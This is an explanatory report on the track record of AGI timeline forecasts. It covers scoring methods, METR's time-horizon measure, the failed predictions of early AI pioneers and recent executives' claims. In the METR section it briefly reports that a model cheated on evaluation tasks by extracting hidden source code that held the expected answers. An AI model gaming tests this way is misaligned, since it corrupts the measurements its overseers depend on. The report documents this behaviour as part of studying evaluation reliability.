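# The track record of AGI timeline forecasts, and whether transformative AI could arrive before a binding treaty

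## What is an AGI timeline forecast, and how can it be scored before AGI exists?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. An AGI timeline forecast is a statement about when such AI will exist. People have made these forecasts since the 1950s. Today they come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting websites, models built on trends in computing power, and the heads of AI companies. Governments and firms use them to plan. They also bear on whether very powerful AI could arrive before a binding treaty, which states usually need years to negotiate and ratify.

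AGI forecasts are hard to score because there is no agreement that AGI has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) is a review of forecasting methods written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. One of its main criticisms is that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts. A forecast is resolved when someone decides, under criteria fixed in advance, whether the event has occurred. The review is a useful overview of the field, but it is a secondary source and isn't systematic. Language models drafted most of the text, which the RAND team then checked and revised.

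### What the forecasts are about

Many forecasts predict something other than AGI. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such AI need not resemble a human mind, and a collection of narrow tools could qualify. The research group AI Impacts uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its surveys to mean unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the same term for machines that carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. Sarma and colleagues use both definitions, so interpreting a summary of HLMI forecasts requires knowing which one the respondents saw.

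The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. The survey avoided all the labels above and asked when AI systems could collectively do a given share of the tasks that people do for pay. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching half of all tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Counted from 2018, those dates are 2028, 2043 and 2068. The paper sets the threshold for transformative AI at half of economically useful work, which points to 2028, but someone who thinks of AGI as a replacement for nearly all human work would quote 2068.

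Forecasts also vary with the wording of the question, even when its content hardly changes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey with two questions that its designers intended to be logically equivalent. The median forecast was 45 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 120 years for AI outperforming people at all jobs.

Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. A system can exist in a laboratory well before customers use it widely, and wide use can come well before any visible effect on the economy. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

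A forecast's criteria for AGI matter most when someone announces that AGI has arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may later date the creation of AGI to about that model. Astra scored 99.9% in one test set-up and 62.7% in another on a puzzle benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which replied that a near-perfect score on the benchmark does not prove AGI. If a forecaster had written only "AGI in 2026", they could now claim success and a critic could deny it, and the forecast's wording would not settle the dispute.

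### What a forecast commits its author to

A single date ("AGI by 2030") is easy to check, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. A probability distribution does, by spreading the probability over many years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked each respondent for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, then fitted a smooth curve to the three answers. For 90% of tasks, the median answers were 10, 25 and 50 years. Headlines usually give only the 50% figure, known as the median date, which leaves out the forty-year range between the 10% and 90% answers.

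Some authors instead describe the course of events they find most likely, called a modal scenario. The best-known is *AI 2027*, a detailed story of AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. The most likely year usually comes earlier than the median because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take a century, which gives the distribution a long right tail. A forecaster might give 2028 a 12% chance, more than any other single year, and still put over half of the probability after 2032. It is therefore a mistake to read the scenario's year as its authors' median.

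A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Sarma and colleagues, for example, forecast that AI agents could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if the 2019 to 2025 trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete continues, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent pace persists. If the condition isn't met, nobody can score the forecast. Many forecasts that seem to give a plain date also depend on an unstated condition, most often that investment keeps growing.

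A median forecast of 2040 cannot be refuted in 2026, because it means only that AGI is as likely to arrive after 2040 as before. The absence of AGI in 2026, or even in 2039, would be consistent with that. If AGI still had not arrived in 2041, the forecaster could correctly point out that they had given this outcome a 50% chance.

Scoring a forecaster on the outcome of 2026 requires the probability they gave to AGI arriving by the end of that year. Suppose one forecaster gave it 5% and another gave it 40%. If the year ends without AGI, the first had assigned 95% to that outcome and the second 60%, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first with a probability of about 61%. This is weak evidence. If the first forecaster is instead compared with a third who gave 1%, the ratio is 0.95/0.99, and the observer learns almost nothing. The arrival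 of AGI would be much stronger evidence, favouring the 40% forecaster over the 5% one by 8 to 1.

### The Brier score and calibration

For questions that do resolve, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one yes-or-no question it is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over several questions one takes the average. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

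The Brier score compresses differences between probabilities near 0% or 100%, which is a real drawback for rare events. If two forecasters gave 2.3% and 8.6% to an event that then happened, their scores would be (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955 and (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835. Both scores are very bad, and they differ by only about 0.12, although the second forecaster thought the event almost four times as likely.

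The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when p equals q.

One bad score proves little about a forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many reasonably independent questions.

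AI forecasting questions are seldom independent. One advance in training can raise scores in both mathematics and coding within the same year, and a forecaster who didn't foresee it will miss on all of those questions. By the standard formula, n questions with an average correlation r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.9 independent questions, so getting all twenty right or wrong may reflect only one or two good guesses or mistakes.

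### Indirect tests

The oldest way to test a forecast is to wait for its predicted date to pass. Until AGI arrives, this can detect only forecasts that were too early. Every missed date counts as a failure, regardless of the forecaster's skill, while a forecast that is forty years too late cannot yet be shown wrong. Comparing groups of old forecasts provides a little more information. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions, in a study cited by Sarma and colleagues, and found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from forecasts that had already failed.

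Smaller events resolve sooner, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four in their survey to gauge respondents' skill, including whether self-driving cars at two levels of autonomy would be available by the end of 2019 and of 2021. Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a good calibration record on resolved questions, but they doubt that this skill carries over to a vague event decades away. They point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people chosen for strong records in earlier contests) and subject experts still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of discussion.

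A milestone can also be reached without bringing AGI much closer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Researchers later found that GPT-4 could guess a deleted answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included the exam. Someone who predicted GPT-4's score would have been right about MMLU, but it is hard to say how much that should count towards a forecast of AGI.

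Some forecasting models use trends in computing power to estimate when AGI will arrive. Their assumptions about spending, hardware prices and algorithms can be checked against what happened later. For example, the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, so the error in a forecast that assumed half that growth can be measured. This check doesn't cover the step from computing power to general intelligence. Many forecasts use the human brain as a yardstick for that step, and estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude. The check can also be circular. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep. Similarly, companies that buy chips because they expect AGI will help make a forecast of chip purchases come true, whether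 or not AGI follows.

One can also track the direction in which forecasters revise. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Time passing without AGI should, by itself, move the median later. If 2026 ends without AGI and nothing else changes, the forecaster who had a median of 2040 and put 5% on the years through 2026 should move the median to the year in which the old curve reached 52.5%, a little after 2040. A large move towards the present therefore means that other news surprised forecasters, and those who are repeatedly surprised in the same direction were probably too slow to update.

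But a revision only lets us compare one forecast with a later one, which may also be wrong. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift is more credible because independent methods show it. In the same review, they also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social circles and incentives, which can produce shared errors. This warning seems stronger than the argument about independent methods, and partly weakens it.

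Finally, one can compare events with a dated scenario and compute a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are exactly on schedule, and 0.5 means each month of the scenario takes two months in reality. Scenarios often begin by continuing existing trends and make their boldest claim later, usually that AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. A good score on the first year does not test that claim. The multiplier also depends on what one measures, which is very often the time horizon.

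### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) bases it on the observation that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, over a hundred in all and mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, with the probability of success falling as the human time rises. In simplified form the curve is

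P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 80%. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, because an agent is more reliable on easier tasks. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported at the time that METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, a gap of nearly two and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, comparing one chart's 50% line with another's 80% line produces an error of about ten months.

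Both figures come from the same fitted curve. It has only two adjustable numbers, so the GPT-5 values also fix the model's 20% horizon, at about 12.5 hours. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an AI system can complete, judged by how long they take humans. People often mistake it for the time the system can work unattended, but agents usually finish much faster than the humans did. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work, because METR compares its human testers to new hires who do not know the project, and its tasks have clear goals that a computer can score. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

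The method only works if the agent fails some of the tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Re-estimating the models on it changed the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. Within weeks METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the 50% point is at or beyond the length of those tasks, and a few results can move it a long way. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* had made the same complaint about the earlier suite, where 14 tasks covered the range that mattered. On 8 May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current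 tasks, so nobody could have used that suite to check a scenario with a 40-hour horizon.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software.

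METR's newest update is from 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account that relies on *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models lag on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

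Figures from actual work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. These estimates imply that in October the agents succeeded half the time on tasks of around two to four hours or less, whereas benchmark measurements had already reached their 16-hour ceiling in May. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and scoring differ and the estimates are OpenAI's own.

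Two careful readers can reach opposite conclusions about whether AI progress is ahead of a forecast or behind it. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's performance on real research work is far behind both *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's trend, based on the length of task that an agent can finish. The same month, the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*, citing a METR investigation that found AI progress at Anthropic running at about twice its earlier speed. Both could be correct, because the length of task an agent can finish is a different measure from how fast a laboratory's models improve. A pace multiplier therefore means little unless its author states what it measures.

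## What happened to the predictions whose dates have passed?

Dated predictions of human-level AI go back to at least 1950, when Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass for a person about 30% of the time in what is now called the Turing test. Old predictions like this one can be judged mostly by whether their dates have passed, without choosing a benchmark. Every prediction that AI would be as capable as people before 2020 failed. But several of the best-known ones were vaguer or more cautious than their reputations suggest, and a journalist may have invented one of the most quoted.

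### The pioneers' predictions

In November 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on behalf of himself and Allen Newell, with whom he had helped write an early program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. The published talk, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. It predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that one would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. It also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

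The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Its deadline was 1967, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, forty years after the prediction instead of ten. Scoring the others depends partly on how one interprets words such as "important" and "considerable". On music, Simon could already point to a computer at the University of Illinois whose compositions a competent judge had called aesthetically interesting, so a generous critic might have counted that prediction as fulfilled early.

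Rapaport and Simon (1998) exchanged emails about the chess prediction a year after Deep Blue's win. Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the equivalent position. He was presumably judging the direction of events rather than their timing, because the chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had forecast.

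Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Lists of failed predictions usually date this to 1965, which puts the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. He doubts that Simon meant general human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This defence seems only partly right, because Simon separated what machines would be able to do from what it would be economical to have them do, and his qualifications concern the second. His technical claim covered any work at all, and it had not come true by either deadline.

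The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Muehlhauser found three other dates in Good's writings. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he gave about 1994, plus or minus ten years. All of these dates passed without such a machine. The 1965 forecast holds up best because Good committed only to a probability above 50%. If he meant 55%, its Brier score is 0.55² ≈ 0.30, only slightly worse than the 0.25 for even odds.

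Marvin Minsky, who later co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". They had not done so when he died in 2016, but he had said only that they might, so this does not prove him wrong. In 1967 he made a firmer prediction that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that period ended in the 1990s, and researchers had not solved the problem by then.

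The boldest prediction attributed to Minsky comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach. It quotes him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent much time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article's other errors make the denial easier to believe. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as able to explore the moon, though it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

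Minsky later said that around 1970 he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so his expectations in 1970 remain unclear. It would be unfair to count the *Life* quotation against him, but the 1967 prediction still failed.

The largest collection of such forecasts has only three published predictions by individuals from the years between 1971 and 1992. AI boomed in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks the boom was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Both points are evidence against the common story that researchers have promised human-level AI in every decade.

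Two of the three predictions came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extended the trend in computing power to the point where it would match his estimate of the brain's. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page, and The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website with no named author, both give his 1988 date as 2010. The Archive's verdict is that the hardware trend held and humanlike ability did not follow from it. The same site lists these later misses:

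| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Outcome, according to the Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | People will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | No superhuman intelligence |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001 | A self-improving AI takes off, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2020 | No such takeoff |
| Jeff Hawkins, 2005 | Genuinely intelligent machines, probably within fifteen years | 2020 | No system met Hawkins's own criteria |
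| Vinod Khosla, 2012 | Technology replaces 80% of what doctors do | 2022 | Employment of doctors grew |
| Chris Urmson, 2015 | Self-driving cars arrive before his son needs a driver's licence | 2020 | Driverless rides only in parts of Phoenix |
| Masayoshi Son, 2017 | Computers beat people on IQ tests within a year | 2018 | No general-purpose system did |

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

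*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, rather than individual misses, which anyone can pick to make a point. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compiled the collection by searching the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with human-level abilities.

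Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the forecaster had given a year with 50% probability, he used that year. For a range he used the midpoint, and for a panel of experts he used the median member's prediction. If someone had dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without correcting it. He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. This choice can matter a lot. If "within about 100 years" is read as a range, its midpoint is fifty years earlier than the date for "in about 100 years", though the two speakers probably meant much the same thing.

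The experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Predictions most often put AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 from experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, so the paper concluded that expert predictions resemble both non-expert predictions and past failures. It also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a half-joking theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected end of life.

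The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data had no column for expertise, but did have one for how each person reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options. That entry appeared 62 times, which matches the number of experts in the paper that made the comparison. It covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts, and it left out experts who offered a model or an argument.

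As a result, Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) confirmed the error and attributed it to a misunderstanding between the two authors about what the data meant. Their comparison does show that predictions resting on authority alone look much like the rest. Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2012 paper in 2026.

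Even with correct labels, groups of 62 and 33 would have been too small to reliably reveal a moderate difference between experts and laypeople. Chance alone would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about a third of the time.

The finding that forecasters prefer dates a couple of decades away has held up better. Armstrong redid the count with four groups (AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else). The first three still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, although he called the data "incredibly sparse".

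AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough revision. The group removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that were not about general AI, added a few that were missing, and ended up with 65. In this version the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait is −0.017, so the rejection of the Maes-Garreau law stands.

AGI researchers have tended to predict earlier dates than other AI researchers, contrary to the claim that all kinds of forecaster predict similar dates. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers. These groups are small, and nobody can yet say which was more accurate. People may choose to work on AGI because they already expect it soon, so the gap may not reflect any special knowledge.

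Failed predictions partly resemble recent ones. Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar time horizons. However, all six made before 1980 had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The founders of the field seem to have been more optimistic than their successors.

Muehlhauser adds a reason to distrust any pattern in these data, which is that about 70% of the 65 predictions come from three sources. The earliest AI scientists made 5, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s made 18, and 23 come from one blogger's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A habit of saying "twenty years" could have spread within one of these groups and would then look like a habit of forecasters in general.

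### Recent claims by researchers and executives

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and they are still in short supply. The Ledger names no author and uses two AI models to check its verdicts, but it links to evidence for this one.

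The Ledger's count of radiologists, however, tests Hinton's advice rather than the prediction about performance that he based it on. A program could read scans better than people while hospitals kept hiring radiologists, because radiologists also do other work. The advice was clearly bad, because a student who followed it in 2016 would have stayed out of a field that is short of staff. Scoring the prediction would require comparing software with radiologists in ordinary clinical work as of 2021, and the Ledger doesn't include that comparison.

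Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. The blogger jessicata, who grades a batch of AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, rates this "mostly false" and notes that it is hard to judge because current systems have uneven abilities. If the claim means smarter at every kind of task, no such system existed by the end of 2025. Musk has also changed his dates. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, in 2022 he gave 2029 as the date for AGI, and in late 2023 he gave about 2026 for AI smarter than the smartest human. In 2025 he said that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

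The most disputed recent claim is by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, which meant September 2025 at the latest. jessicata judged the prediction "false in the relevant sense", and commenters argued over the qualification because Amodei had not said which code he meant or how to count it.

One commenter took Amodei to mean lines of code, the most natural measure of an amount of code. jessicata replied that a share of all the lines in the world is meaningless, since anyone can write a script that produces millions of them, and proposed counting code that large technology companies adopt. jessicata expected that share to have been below 90%. The commenter then checked the transcript and found that Amodei had been talking about jobs, which suggests he meant economically useful code. Someone else linked to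 an assessment that the claim was untrue even of lines written at Anthropic. Anthropic may not be the most favourable case, though, because firms that do routine programming might well rely on AI more than a company working on something new.

None of the participants offered an interpretation in which the prediction came true, and the commenter who pressed for a fairer reading also thought Amodei was probably wrong. It is still unclear how far off he was. He was a few months early if the true share was 80%, but had badly misjudged the state of the technology if it was 30%. He could have prevented the dispute by specifying which companies he meant and how to count the share.

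These claims are typical of the near-term predictions that jessicata graded for 2025. Of the eleven, one was correct, one was partly correct, and nine were wrong or probably wrong. Eight of those nine overestimated AI progress. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. Another predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best score was 37.2%.

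The Ledger lists one hit and four misses. The hit is the forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard that year with 35 points out of 42. The Ledger credits the forecast to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who had bet on it against the researcher Paul Christiano. However, a bet is weaker than a prediction, because betting on an unlikely event can be sensible if the odds are good.

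### How the sceptics did

Sceptics have an advantage in this kind of scoring. "AGI will not arrive by 2000" comes true if nothing happens, and only the arrival of AGI could refute "AGI is impossible". A fair test needs narrower claims about what machines would be unable to do.

The best-known early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 1965. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s AI methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when other passages make clear that he meant one programmed with the methods of the time, which relied on explicit rules and symbols. Today's neural networks run on digital computers, so such claims have held up only if they are read as he intended. Defenders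 of Simon and Amodei ask for the same charitable reading.

The librarian Mortimer Taube did worse. In 1961 he argued that computers could not translate, because words in different languages do not match one to one, so translation needs intuition, which computers cannot have. He set no time limit on this claim, and software now translates for millions of people every day. A government advisory committee was more careful in 1966, when it reported only that machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect". The committee was right, and the United States cancelled its funding for the field.

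Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, may have the best record of anyone from that period. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a different kind of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function and large groups of components work together. This fairly describes a neural network, although today's networks are software on conventional chips. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two, and there were none. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, a bridge to cross "if we ever have to cross it at all".

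Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent less than fifteen hours reading in the early 1960s, he might have believed the optimists, and that after more than forty hours he would probably have sided with Shannon. He admits that he made this guess knowing how things turned out.

At a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the enthusiasm for expert systems, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that expectations might be too high and could end in disaster. He called the danger an "AI winter", which became the name for the slump that followed.

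Among current sceptics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the only fully correct prediction in jessicata's list for 2025. He said that no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks by the end of the year. One task is to write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. jessicata thought AI might manage the reading-comprehension task, and a commenter added the coding task, for a total of two. Marcus also said he would not be shocked if AI reliably solved none of them. That remark has less support, but "not shocked" is too weak to score as a prediction.

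jessicata's own sceptical prediction failed. In 2023 jessicata posed a small puzzle, to write a sequence of twenty words with certain repetitions, and predicted that even if AI could solve it by 2025, something similar and easy for people would probably remain out of reach. By January 2026, two leading models solved the original puzzle at the first attempt, and jessicata marked the prediction false for having underestimated the progress of language models.

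### Dates still open

Several well-known predictions have deadlines within the next few years. The ones below come from jessicata's collection of statements made in 2025, except for Kurzweil's and Bostrom's.

| Forecaster | Claim | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Superintelligence, "for sure" | End of 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
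| Taylor G. Lunt (sceptic) | AI will not substantially speed up software projects | End of 2027 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 50% chance of AGI | 2028 |
| Andrew Critch, AI researcher | 75% chance of AI that can cheaply replace people in most jobs, weighted by the power those jobs carry | End of 2028 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AGI, "probably" | January 2029, when the US president's term ends |
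| Ray Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Matthew Barnett (sceptic) | No year of US economic growth above 15% | End of 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AI that can invent theories on the level of relativity | About 2028 to 2030 |
| Nick Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI in the first third of the century | 2033 |

Some of these predictions will be easier to score than others. Musk did not hedge, so his will count fully against him if superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2026. Legg gave even odds, so his Brier score will be 0.25 whatever happens. The result for Kurzweil depends on which version of the Turing test is used, because a short chat with a casual judge is far easier to pass than a long interrogation by an expert. Barnett's prediction is the least ambiguous because official statistics will settle it.

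### Do past failures count against present forecasts?

So far, only forecasts that were too early can have failed, which weakens the common argument that old failures are a reason to discount today's forecasts. Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2040, and that in 2000 a hundred people made predictions spread evenly between 2010 and 2070. Their median would be 2040, so as a group they would be exactly right. Yet by the end of 2026 more than a quarter of their dates would have passed, and anyone who looked only at those predictions would find a failure rate of 100%, the same as if the forecasters were hopeless. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection the median date is 2030, so about half of the predictions are still open.

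The failures are also not independent. When fifteen people predict AGI by various dates and it doesn't arrive, all fifteen predictions fail for the same reason.

Lists of failed predictions add their own selection bias. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions collects misses by design, and it tends to present them in ways that make them look worse. It lists the 1970 *Life* quotation under Minsky's name without mentioning his denial. It gives the researcher Andrew Ng a deadline of 2021 for a claim that he dated only "now or in the near future". It also has Kurzweil predicting that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019, while Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling 2029 one of his "key (and consistent)" predictions, so one of the two accounts is probably wrong. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) ran into a related problem when he tried to score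 old long-range forecasts of all kinds. Many were too imprecise to judge, so anyone who scores them has to supply the missing details.

Another bias comes from who chooses to publish a forecast. Most early publications on AI contained none, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write one. jessicata makes the same point about 2025, arguing that people who publish striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect a lot from it. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. The most prominent forecasts are therefore weak evidence of what the average researcher believed.

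A run of missed dates is compatible with an event being far away or about to happen. By 1996, Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion was 29 years overdue. Anyone who concluded from this that it would not happen soon would have been wrong within a year.

The mistakes in reasoning behind the old failures are more useful than the failures themselves. Some early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, but Deep Blue later beat the world champion without doing so. The record since 1957 is a good reason to doubt any current forecast that also infers general ability from success on one kind of task without evidence for that inference. It is a much weaker objection to a forecast that gives such evidence, or that predicts only the next result in a series measured for years.

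## How well have surveys of AI researchers held up?

Unlike published predictions, surveys also reach researchers who would never have announced a date. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Over those eight years, its combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2042. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do several dozen narrower tasks, and it has already done some of them.

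### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected 20,066 email addresses that year, 18,459 of which worked. It first offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another of the same size. The group offered money responded more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

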